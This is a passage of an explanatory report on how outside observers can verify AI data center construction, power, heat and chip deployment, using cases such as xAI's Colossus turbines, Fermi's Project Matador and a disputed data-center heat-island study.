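The Federation of American Scientists examined Colossus, the data center xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which the analyst has to count separately. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The Federation calls this range consistent with the published capacity of 300 megawatts, but it would also have been consistent with 250 or 450.

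The substations allowed a more precise estimate. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image of the site marking a small 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A later image shows a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the small substation and 142 from the new one, and had asked for another 150.

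The inference was nearly right, but the Federation made it from an image taken five months after the utility's announcement, so it was not a blind prediction. The inference also depended on the utility having labeled a similar substation nearby. Without such a label, the size of the concrete slab would be much weaker evidence. Substations also don't account for power generated on site, which xAI was doing with gas turbines at Colossus.

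### Construction progress against company announcements

Photographs of construction need much less interpretation than fan counts. The Federation divides the work into stages that an observer can follow in order: land clearing, hall layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test the site before it opens. Images from the foundation stage may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold, before the roof hides the layout.

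The Federation applied this to a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data center builder, had announced 20 halls of 5 megawatts each there.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Images |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| October 2024 | Work has begun; the site will be operational by the third quarter of 2025 | A marked-out perimeter and a dark line of disturbed ground |
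| April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete; the initial phase is due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished on April 3 |
| Late May and June 2025 | None | Concrete slabs going down over the foundation layer |
| August 2025 | None | Steelwork approaching completion, with the eastern end still exposed |
| November 2025 | None | Significant progress on the roof |

The announcement that work had begun was accurate, but Khazna's April 21 announcement about steel was probably inaccurate. The nearest image was taken eighteen days earlier, so it does not disprove the claim on its own. The images from May to August are stronger evidence because they show foundation work still under way and steel still going up. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

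The original opening date also looked doubtful from the start, because data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning and Khazna had promised to have this one operational in less than a year. Its revised date of December 2026 fits the pace of work in the images much better.

Fermi America, which is developing a data center campus called Project Matador near Amarillo, Texas, raised $746 million when it went public in October 2025. It planned to finish the first million square feet by April 2026 and generate a gigawatt of power by the end of that year. *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026), by Cleanview, a firm that sells data on planned data centers, compared those plans with monthly satellite images. Fermi's website described the initial phase of construction as complete, but Cleanview found that no building had begun to rise. The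 site looked essentially the same in April as it had in February.

Cleanview also compared Matador with other large projects at the same age. The developer Crusoe finished the shell of its first building at Abilene within six months of starting work. With crews working day and night, it took 13 months from raising the first walls to opening a 200-megawatt phase. Cleanview estimated that at that speed Fermi could open its first buildings in May 2027 at the earliest, even if it signed a tenant immediately.

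Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) is only a partial check on the images, because Cleanview had given Axios its report before publication. But Axios also contacted the company. Fermi's chief executive admitted that he might have misunderstood the supply chain for cooling equipment. Its finance chief had told investors in March that further construction would wait for a tenant and financing, and the company had disclosed to the securities regulator that it no longer expected to meet its target for 2026. These statements confirm the delay more firmly than a second set of photographs would. They also explain the delay, whereas photographs of an empty lot cannot show whether the company lacks a tenant, a permit or a chiller.

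In June 2026, Fermi announced that a contractor had finished excavating the sites for six gas turbines. In August, Bleeker (2026) reported in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* that the company had found its first major customer. ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD has since agreed to provide credit support for a first data center with 222 megawatts of IT power. Anyone with a recent image can check the excavations, but they would need to see a contract to check the customer or the credit support.

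At both Ajman and Matador, the company used a phrase vague enough to defend. "Initial phase" could mean little more than leveling the ground. A regulator or investor who plans to check progress from above should ask for reports on details visible in photographs, such as the number of finished roofs or installed cooling units.

Even when the terms are clear, people can interpret the same site differently. According to one entry in the New Carlisle record, no foundations were visible on newly cleared land in early June 2026, but according to another, several were visible there in May. Opening dates are even less certain. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that a building at New Carlisle starts operating about five months after its roof is finished, and it adjusts this estimate when equipment looks incomplete. At Fairwater, an observer could have mistaken the first building for a working data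 center for nearly seven months. Its cooling equipment and generators looked finished in September 2025, but Microsoft gave April 2026 as the date it became operational.

### Installed capacity, current use and chip type

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was hard to tell from images how many chips a data center has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation replies that images can still independently verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

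The two positions are compatible, and the evidence since then supports both. Photographs show construction well because the changes are large and an observer can photograph the same site month after month. They show installed capacity reasonably well if the cooling equipment is outdoors and the analyst identifies it correctly. Heim and Pilz were arguably too pessimistic about power if they meant the maximum a site can draw, but they were right to be pessimistic about the amount it actually draws.

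Epoch AI states that its data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. An observer can apply this general figure to a site but could not confirm it from a photograph. An ordinary satellite image can show a fan but not how fast it is turning. The Federation notes that once a building is finished, vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity, and they show little more than that staff are there. At a data center run largely by software, even a full parking lot would be a poor guide to how heavily the computers are being used.

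Chip type is just as hard to see, and it greatly affects computing power. In the Omaha record, the first and third buildings each have 79 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that the first has computing power equal to 40,000 H100 chips and the third 111,000. The difference comes from the newer chips that Google probably had available when the third building opened, which the analysts infer from separate estimates of what Google owns, not from the photographs. If Google put newer chips in the first building, the building's computing power could more than double without any change to the towers outside.

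Analysts therefore have to get chip numbers elsewhere, often from the owner. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry from Epoch AI's map that lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips as operating at one site. The analysts based this partly on turbines that appeared to be connected and partly on Elon Musk's tweets. The turbines were independent evidence that the site had power, but the chip count relied at least partly on Musk's word.

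## Heat, light and exhaust as evidence of operation

To tell whether the servers in a finished data center are on, an observer needs to look for something that changes when they run, such as turning fans, warmer cooling equipment or, at a site that makes its own electricity, exhaust.

Moving fans sometimes show up in ordinary satellite images. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, the group's record of a Meta data center in Utah, cites colored "motion artifacts" on many of the fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. A fan blade moves in that time, so its colors don't line up the way a parked truck's do. The artifacts show that a fan is turning, but not that servers are running, because testing the cooling system before any servers arrive would produce the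 same artifacts.

### What a thermal sensor measures

The infrared radiation from a surface rises steeply with its temperature:

radiated power per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

A surface radiates εσT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. A roof at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.95 radiates about 436 watts per square meter. If its emissivity is 0.90, it radiates 413, and an analyst who assumes 0.95 will underestimate its temperature by 4°C. Comparing the same roof on two dates removes most of this error, unless the owner repainted it in between.

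Server heat leaves a building through the cooling equipment, so the roof is the wrong place to look for it. The roof is insulated, and the sun heats it far more than the computers below do. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled condensers discharge air 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal satellites use, so their sensors mostly record the metal that the warm air has heated.

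Pixel size determines whether this heat stands out. Suppose the fictional firm Larkfield has 12 chillers at its own building, each covering 30 square meters and 10°C warmer than the ground around it. Together they would cover 3.6 percent of a 100-meter Landsat pixel and raise its average temperature by about 0.4°C, which a damp parking lot could hide. In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, each chiller would fill two or three pixels.

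Even a sharp thermal image measures only temperature, not power. The heat a chiller removes is proportional to its airflow multiplied by how much it warms the air. To remove 1.5 megawatts with a 10°C rise, it has to move about 125 cubic meters of air per second. If the load falls by half and the fans slow to half speed, the air comes out just as warm. A thermal image can therefore distinguish a running chiller from an idle one much more reliably than a busy one from a half-loaded one. The load on an evaporative cooling tower is even harder to judge, because much of the heat leaves as vapor.

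### The Rockdale image

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site are active or dormant. SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 megawatts.

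This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and SatVu published no electricity data with it. The company also describes the activity as near-real-time, but the picture was probably about two years old, because SatVu's first satellite stopped working in December 2023 and its second launched only in March 2026. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises investors oversight "regardless of weather", but thermal infrared does not pass through cloud.

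Other thermal work gives only limited support. Friedland (2025), at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, used Landsat images from the first half of 2022 to show that a data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings. He did not compare its temperature with its electricity use, and a large roof can be warm for other reasons. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) tested drone images of college buildings and could properly identify thermal anomalies only at a resolution of 1 meter or finer. Camera angle mattered even more than resolution. A row of chillers is larger than a leaky window, so a resolution of 3.5 meters may be enough to find the row but not to assess each fan.

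No independent comparison of satellite thermal readings with a data center's metered load appears to be public. In a fairly simple test, someone with access to the meter would photograph the same site at several known loads, in similar weather, and ask an analyst who had not seen the meter readings to rank the images by load. A Texas bitcoin mine would be a good site because miners there often switch off machines when electricity is expensive. Until somebody publishes such a test, SatVu's images are reasonable evidence that equipment is on, but weak evidence of how many megawatts it uses.

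Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to decide whether a site is operating. A drone can resolve individual fans, but someone has to fly it nearby.

### The heat-island study

In the much-publicized *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, using coarse images of thousands of sites. Their land surface temperatures came from NASA's MODIS sensors and covered 2004 to 2024 on a 500-meter grid. From a database of more than 11,000 data centers, they selected the 8,472 outside dense urban areas to reduce interference from factories, roads and home heating. They then removed seasonal patterns, outliers and faulty records, which left 6,733 data points.

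For each site, they compared one month's temperature with the months before it:

rise = temperature in a given month − average temperature over the previous *k* months

With a baseline of five years (*k* = 60), the average rise around the opening date was 2.07°C. Rises ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C, with most between 1.5°C and 2.4°C. Marinoni and colleagues repeated the calculation for rings around each site. They found that the rise was still 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away, fell to 30 percent of the full effect within 7 kilometers, and persisted to some degree out to 10 kilometers. About 343 million people live within 10 kilometers of the sites.

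Paddison (2026), in *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers*, reported for CNN that data centers were making life hotter for more than 340 million people. The study it covered does not support that wording, because it measured the temperature of roofs, soil and pavement rather than air. The population figure counts residents near the sites and does not establish that any of them felt a change.

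If the study were right that the heat comes from computing, anyone with free satellite data could tell when a data center had started work. Marinoni and colleagues state that this is an assumption, and they suggest more efficient algorithms and hardware to reduce the heat. But they did not compare data centers with other new buildings.

The writer Andy Masley argues that the satellites only recorded new roofs and parking lots. On a sunny day these can be at least 20°C hotter than grass. At a 20°C difference, covering a tenth of a 500-meter cell would raise its average by 2°C. A modest site has the 25,000 square meters of roof and pavement needed to do that. A rise of 9°C would take 112,500 square meters, which a large campus could easily have. Masley attributes the warming farther out to the warehouses, roads and power lines that tend to be built in the same areas.

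Others have raised the same doubt. David Smeulders, a professor of energy technology in Eindhoven, says in IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026) that the study seems robust, but asks whether the size of the sites explains the warming better than their computing. Judge points out in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026) that most of the sites were 10 to 20 megawatt facilities from before the AI boom. Judge works for Uptime Institute, which serves the data center industry, but his objection about size does not depend on his affiliation.

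The regional examples in the study have the same problem. Marinoni and colleagues cite the Bajío in Mexico, where the ground warmed by about 2°C over twenty years as data centers arrived. Masley replies that the region also received $37.6 billion in foreign investment between 2004 and 2019, nearly two-thirds of it in manufacturing. Another of their examples, Aragón in Spain, has a single cluster of solar farms that covers 650 hectares.

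### Testing the two explanations

Server heat and new pavement should leave different patterns.

| | Server heat | Roofs and paving |
|---|---|---|
| When the surface warms | Gradually after opening, as the halls fill with servers | During construction |
| What makes the rise larger | More megawatts | More built area and more sunshine |
| What a new warehouse shows | Little or no rise | A similar rise |

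The published curve fits neither server heat nor pavement well. It is flat until around the opening month, then jumps, and is flat again about a month later. Operators usually add servers over many months, so their heat should produce a gradual rise. Builders clear the land long before opening, so pavement should produce an earlier rise.

Comparing baselines is another way to test the pavement explanation. If construction had warmed a site by 2°C six months before it opened, the average for the previous 12 months would already include half of that warming, and the calculated rise would be only 1°C. Against a ten-year baseline, it would be 1.9°C. Marinoni and colleagues found a rise of 2.03°C against the 12-month baseline and 2.12°C against the ten-year one, so according to their data, the ground hardly warmed during construction.

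Masley says he cannot explain the jump. He first suggested that builders add roofs and parking lots at the end, but withdrew the part about roofs after readers told him that a finished roof is often cooler than a construction site. He also suspects that many opening dates in the database, which is not public, mark the end of construction. Some may, but when averaged over thousands of sites, inaccurate dates would normally blur a jump across several months rather than sharpen it.

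The narrow spread of results is also odd. Weather alone can easily move a site's monthly average by a degree or more. If those swings had a standard deviation of 1.5°C and data centers caused an average rise of 2°C, about 9 percent of sites, or roughly 600 of the 6,733, would still have been cooler than usual in their opening month. Yet the lowest figure in the study is a rise of 0.3°C. The removal of outliers might account for this, or the data processing might have produced the jump. Until other researchers can repeat the calculation, the curve is poor evidence for either explanation.

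A control group would help more than further argument about the curve. Researchers could choose warehouses built on similar land in the same years and subtract their temperature change from that of the data centers. If data centers warmed by 2.0°C and warehouses by 1.8°C, only 0.2°C could be attributed to the servers. Night images would be especially useful because the servers keep running when the sun isn't heating the roofs.

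A later study took roughly this approach. Harper (2026) summarizes it for the publisher of *Environmental Research Letters* in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jiawei Jing's team used 13 years of thermal images to compare 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites. By day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields it replaced. At night, the temperature directly over the buildings barely changed, and the cluster as a whole warmed by less than 0.3°C. In drier and continental climates, the team found that nighttime warming began during construction, before anyone had installed servers, and matched that of ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses.

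These results are strong evidence against server heat as the cause of a 2°C rise. They also complicate Masley's account, since the Tokyo buildings cooled the surface by day. Whether a new building warms or cools a pixel seems to depend on its roof and on what stood there before. Jing works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the outcome. *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a strongly partisan HeadTopics article, attributes the daytime figure to a single primary site, so that figure may also rest on limited evidence.

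### The energy balance

Calculating how much heat a data center can spread over the land makes the dispute easier to judge. Sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter at noon under a clear sky, and an average of very roughly 200 over day, night and the seasons.

| Heat released | Area | Watts per square meter | Share of average sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | Circle of 10 km radius | 3.2 | 1.6% |
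| 1 GW | 1 km² | 1,000 | 500% |
| 15 MW | Circle of 4.5 km radius | 0.24 | 0.1% |
| 15 MW | One 500-meter cell | 60 | 30% |

A gigawatt site on one square kilometer releases as much heat as the noon sun delivers there, and it does so day and night. Spread over a 10-kilometer radius, the same heat adds little to the sunlight.

Masley estimates that an outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree it warms. At that rate, a gigawatt spread across the larger circle could warm the ground by at most about 0.3°C, even if all the heat reached the surface. Warming everything within 4.5 kilometers by 1°C would take about 640 megawatts. The typical site in the heat-island study had 10 to 20 megawatts, about 30 to 60 times too little. Jing's team calculated separately that regional warming of the claimed size would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the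 facilities could release.

Masley's example is less decisive than he suggests. He spreads 100 megawatts over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometers, which gives 12.5 watts per square meter, and compares this with the 15 needed for the 1.5°C rise in the study. These figures are close, so his conclusion that server heat explains only 1 to 3 percent of the rise depends on his estimate that 2 to 5 percent of that heat reaches the ground. Before applying that estimate, a gigawatt site would supply 125 watts per square meter over the same circle, more than the 15 needed.

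Wind is the main reason the ground stays cool. Suppose 100 megawatts of heat enters a stream of air 500 meters wide and 50 meters deep, moving at 3 meters per second. About 90,000 kilograms of air pass every second, and each kilogram needs roughly 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, so the stream warms by about 1.1°C. Once the heat has spread through a stream 2 kilometers wide and 200 meters deep, the warming is only 0.07°C.

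Measurements near Phoenix agree with this fairly well. Between June and October 2025, researchers from Arizona State University drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centers of 36 to 169 megawatts, measuring upwind and downwind at the same time. The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and up to 2.2°C warmer at its peak. The difference was detectable up to about 500 meters from the site. Some of it may have come from hot pavement, which the researchers did not test for by taking the same measurements around a warehouse.

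For an outside observer, measurements from cars are more useful than the satellite averages. A driver on a public road could check whether a large site is giving off heat, and the wind direction would help identify the source. Repeating the drive at night would reduce the effect of the sun. The method would be much less reliable for a small site, or for two data centers on the same street.

### The Memphis and Southaven turbines

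Gas turbines are much easier to check than chillers because their exhaust leaves the stack at several hundred degrees. They also often need air permits, so counting them can have legal consequences. The best-known case is xAI's use of turbines at its Colossus data centers.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis. An aerial photograph taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center on March 31, 2025, helped establish that there were 35. A good satellite image would also have shown them. The Federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to remove them. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

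A count of machines does not show how many are running. Memphis's mayor said in 2025 that only 15 of the 35 machines were on and the rest were in storage. The law center then released thermal pictures in which 33 appeared hot. Thermal imaging worked well here because the question was whether each machine was on or off. The pictures could not show how many hours each machine had run over the year, which matters more for its total pollution.

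The same company, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, has since built a much larger plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its Colossus 2 data center. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that by July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than twice the number the company had acknowledged. Together they had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, or about 26 each on average.

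Black fabric covers the fence at Southaven, so a passerby sees little more than the tops of the stacks and the shimmer of hot exhaust. The fabric does not block the view from above. The site's $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the turbines, whose drone Gaffney compares to a plane that never finishes taking off. This noise is also evidence of operation. A microphone outside the fence could record when it starts and stops, though probably not how many of the 69 turbines are running.

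Better photographic counts of the turbines at Southaven have not settled the legal dispute, because a court has to decide which rules apply to them. Mississippi had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 and called the operation an unpermitted power plant. In June, the US Justice Department moved to intervene on the company's side and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The turbines were still running as of Gaffney's report in September.

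Southaven also shows that an organization's power generation can release much of its heat away from its computers. If the turbines turn 35 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, they give off about 3,300 megawatts of waste heat in Mississippi at full output. The electricity becomes heat in Tennessee, where the servers are. An observer who measured heat only around the data center would miss the larger source, and might not be able to tell from the power plant's heat alone whose computers it served.

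### Nitrogen dioxide from gas plants

Whether a satellite can detect a gas plant by its nitrogen dioxide depends largely on the plant's size. Suppose a plant emits 0.45 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, a plausible figure for turbines without catalytic cleaning. At 1,000 megawatts, it would emit 125 grams per second. The amount in the air above each square meter is:

extra gas per square meter = emission rate ÷ (wind speed × width of the pixel)

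With a wind of 5 meters per second, the exhaust would add 5 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per square kilometer across a pixel 5 kilometers wide. Satellites detect about as much over a large city. The real signal would be smaller, because some of the nitrogen oxides are nitric oxide, which these sensors do not measure.

A gigawatt plant in open country could therefore show up, particularly if analysts average many days with similar wind. A 100-megawatt plant would add a tenth as much, and catalytic cleaning could remove around nine-tenths of either plant's signal. Around Memphis, highways and a large cargo airport emit the same gas. Analysts could compare upwind and downwind readings from before and after the turbines arrived, but they would still have trouble telling 30 running turbines from 40.

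Regional trends are even harder to trace to one site. *Towards A Comprehensive Assessment of AI’s Environmental Impact* (2024) uses satellite data to track environmental conditions around Northern Virginia's data centers and reports changes in several measures. The region has many data centers, so even a change caused by computing would not identify the organization responsible.

### Night lights

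Night-light data are good at showing where people have electricity. Friedland gives the example of Houston in February 2021, when a winter storm cut off power and whole districts went dark in NASA's images. But a brighter light at a data center doesn't necessarily mean that its computers are busier.

The assumption fails because almost no light from the servers leaves the building. The outdoor lamps illuminate roads, fences and parking lots. If a 50-megawatt site has 100 kilowatts of outdoor lighting, the lamps use 0.2 percent of its power. Its operator could double the computing load without switching on another lamp. In a blackout, backup generators may keep both the lamps and the servers on, so even the method that worked for Houston could fail.

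A site's brightness can also fall as its power use rises. Crews working at night need floodlights and remove them when the building is finished, so a satellite could record the site getting darker in the same months that its servers start up. Night lights are more useful for tracking construction at a remote site, where there are few other lamps in the same pixel.

On-site gas generation adds little light because turbines burn gas inside a metal casing. The satellites that record city lights can also detect gas flares, which burn in the open, and Friedland describes a monitoring system that checks more than 20,000 hot sites every night. But a plant as large as Southaven's could run at full power and show little more than its security lamps in night-light data.

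## Electricity, water and chip-supply records

The companies that supply a data center keep their own records, at least for billing. An electricity meter can show how much power a site is using, which photographs and heat images leave uncertain. But most of these records are confidential, and some contain only what the customer told the supplier.

### What utilities and grid operators record

A company that wants power for a new site has to tell the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and by when. The utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the load and, for a large site, involves the regional grid operator. The company's request can be the earliest record of a data center, written before anyone clears the land.

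| Record | Contents | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Location, megawatts, planned date | Utility and grid operator; the public sometimes gets totals |
| Customer meter | Energy used in each hour or quarter-hour, highest demand | Utility and customer; regulators and courts on request |
| Substation measurements | Power flow every few seconds | Utility and grid operator |
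| Disturbance report | Sudden losses of load and their cause | Utility, grid operator and reliability regulator; the public may get a summary |

Some connection data becomes public. Epoch AI has used reports of new loads from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. Many of the loads reported in 2024 were large data centers. But a connection request records only an intention, and developers often approach several utilities about the same project, so adding up requests can count one data center several times.

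The electricity meter is the best single record of activity. In the earlier example, the chillers at Larkfield's building suggested a facility power of 21 megawatts. If the meter shows a steady 6 megawatts, most of the servers are probably idle or missing. In a shared building, however, the utility may meter only the landlord, who uses separate meters to divide the bill among tenants.

A sudden loss of load can also reveal how much power data centers were drawing. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center load dropped off the grid within minutes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power and that the utility had not disconnected them. The drop showed that those sites had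 been drawing at least 1,500 megawatts, but the published review did not name them. A recorder plugged into an ordinary outlet could have detected the brief rise in the grid's frequency but could not have located the cause, because the frequency rises almost equally across the eastern half of the country.

### What on-site generation removes from the record

A utility's meter measures only the power a site draws from the grid. If a data center uses 100 megawatts and generates 70 of them with its own gas turbines, the meter shows 30. An observer who mistook that for the site's total power use would underestimate the computing by more than two-thirds.

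The missing power leaves records elsewhere. At 35 percent efficiency, generating 70 megawatts takes about 200 megawatts of gas, or roughly 450,000 cubic meters a day. That much gas requires a pipeline, so the gas supplier has a meter too, and in the United States the turbines normally need an air permit. Solar panels with batteries have no fuel supplier, but enough panels to average 70 megawatts would cover several square kilometers and be visible in satellite images.

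Outside observers therefore need both energy accounts. With only one, they cannot tell whether Larkfield's electricity bill is falling because it has shut down servers or because it is running generators.

### Estimating electricity use without the meter

Researchers who cannot get meter readings have to start from capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, which Guidi and colleagues published in June 2026, does this for 403 very large American data centers that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. A commercial data provider, Baxtel, supplied the capacity of 397 of them. For each site, the calculation is:

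annual electricity = facility capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor

The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, so together they could draw about 16 gigawatts, or 141 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity. Guidi and colleagues could not observe the load factor, which is the share of its capacity that a site uses on average over the year, so they calculated total annual use for four possible values.

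| Load factor | Basis | Electricity, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers; building sized for their rated maximum power | 68 |
| 0.58 (central) | Ordinary servers; building sized for their measured maximum power | 82 |
| 0.663 | Earlier estimates of how hard servers work | 93 |
| 0.70 | Many sites training AI models | 99 |

The value of 0.663 comes from assuming that servers run at full power 48.8 percent of the time and draw 34.2 percent of full power otherwise. Guidi and colleagues prefer a lower value because a building's electrical equipment has spare capacity. Engineers size it for the hottest days, add a safety margin and often leave space for more servers. A building with busy servers can therefore use little more than half of its electrical capacity.

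The results amount to 1.5 to 2.2 percent of American electricity consumption. Guidi and colleagues compared them with the total for all the country's hyperscale sites, which International Energy Agency estimates imply is about 120 terawatt-hours. Their 403 sites would account for 56 to 82 percent of that. This is a reasonable check on the order of magnitude, but both totals are estimates rather than meter readings from the sites.

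The method is much weaker for a single building, because every site gets the same load factor. In the central scenario, the estimate for any 36-megawatt data center is 183 gigawatt-hours a year, whether it is full or has no servers. The method is useful for planning a region's power supply, but it can't show whether a particular organization is running the computers it claims to run.

The study also shows that capacity estimates based on floor area can be unreliable. Guidi and colleagues made such estimates for the six sites without a reported figure, using a statistical model that also took account of climate and grid region. The model explained 81 percent of the variation in capacity in one test, but only 49 percent over repeated random tests, with an average error of about 10 megawatts, or a quarter of a typical site's capacity. These errors have little effect on the national estimate,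 because leaving out the six sites changes the total by only about 1 percent. They would matter much more to an observer who had only a building's dimensions and had to rely entirely on such a model.

For its carbon figures, the study also assumes that a power plant generating 10 percent of a region's electricity supplies 10 percent of what the data centers there consume. Its central estimate is about 45 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. The plant data may miss generators at the data centers themselves, so the method could assign grid emissions to a site that burns its own gas.

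### What water records add

Water use can show that a data center is giving off heat if the site cools by evaporation. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 10-megawatt site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 360 cubic meters a day. A cooling tower must also regularly drain some water, because evaporation leaves salts behind. With a common setting, it might drain another 120 cubic meters a day, so the water meter would show 480.

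Published estimates of water use vary so much because people often call four different quantities "use". *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) distinguishes them as input, discharge, consumption and withdrawal. In the example, the facility takes in 480 cubic meters and discharges 120, so it consumes 360. Withdrawal is the amount taken from a river or aquifer. If the utility loses a tenth of its water through leaking pipes, it has to withdraw about 533 cubic meters to supply the facility.

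Masanet reviewed 31 studies and found that differences in their design could change the water-use estimate for a single American example by a factor of roughly 24. Cooling systems account for some of the variation. Some studies also count the water that power plants use to make the electricity, including evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, and many do not explain how they treated hydropower. An investigator checking one organization can avoid most of this variation by asking only how much water its site takes in and discharges.

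A low water reading is poor evidence that a site is idle. Masanet describes a design in which liquid at 45°C cools the chips and then passes through a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. This design can operate in outside air of up to about 40°C and needs almost no water once the pipes are full. Larkfield's air-cooled chillers don't evaporate water either. Even at a site with cooling towers, water use changes with the weather, so an investigator should compare the same month in different years.

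A large closed cooling system needs a lot of water once, when its pipes are filled shortly before the site opens. Masanet notes that analysts rarely count this initial fill. It may appear as a one-time jump on the water meter, which could help date the start of operations at a site that uses very little water afterward.

Many large operators do not disclose water use by site, but water utilities are often public bodies, so outsiders have a better chance of seeing their records than those of a private electricity company. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret after a newspaper asked for the figures. It dropped the case in 2022 and released records showing that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. European Union rules now require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use,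 but the public sees only combined figures.

### Chips sold and chips located

Electricity and water records help only after someone has found the site. Chip sales allow a check on how much remains to be found. If manufacturers have sold far more chips than observers can place in known buildings, the rest must be somewhere else. Epoch AI expresses the result as coverage:

coverage = computing capacity at located sites ÷ computing capacity of all deployed AI chips

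Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, which implies an unlocated share of 21 to 70 percent. Coverage is a ratio of two estimates, and the numerator is the sum of Epoch AI's capacity estimates for individual sites.

The bottom half starts with sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing, but not regular sales figures for each type of chip. Epoch AI splits the revenue among the types using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. If H100 sales brought in $10 billion, Nvidia sold 400,000 of them at $25,000 each, or about 310,000 at $32,000 each. Estimates for Google's and Amazon's own chips require other methods, and the Amazon estimates are the least certain.

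A statement by Nvidia's chief executive provides a partial check on Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is within about 2 percent of his, but its Blackwell estimate is 15 percent too low. The Hopper comparison is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI had adjusted its H100 prices partly to fit his statement.

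Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform the same number of operations per second. It counts a recent Google chip, the TPUv7, as about 2.3 H100s. It includes chips once they are delivered, even if nobody has installed them, and does not subtract retired chips. In most of its 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

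Chips can be delivered well before they are used. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. An observer who ignored this delay would have counted a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity as missing, when much of it was probably still in boxes or in unfinished data centers.

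### Why most of the missing chips are uncatalogued

Coverage has risen quickly as analysts have added sites. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the computing capacity delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives 26 percent for the end of March 2026, based on 5.2 million located H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that coverage had reached 44 percent by September, with 86 sites. Epoch AI usually starts from public reports, so much of the increase probably came from cataloguing sites that had already been reported.

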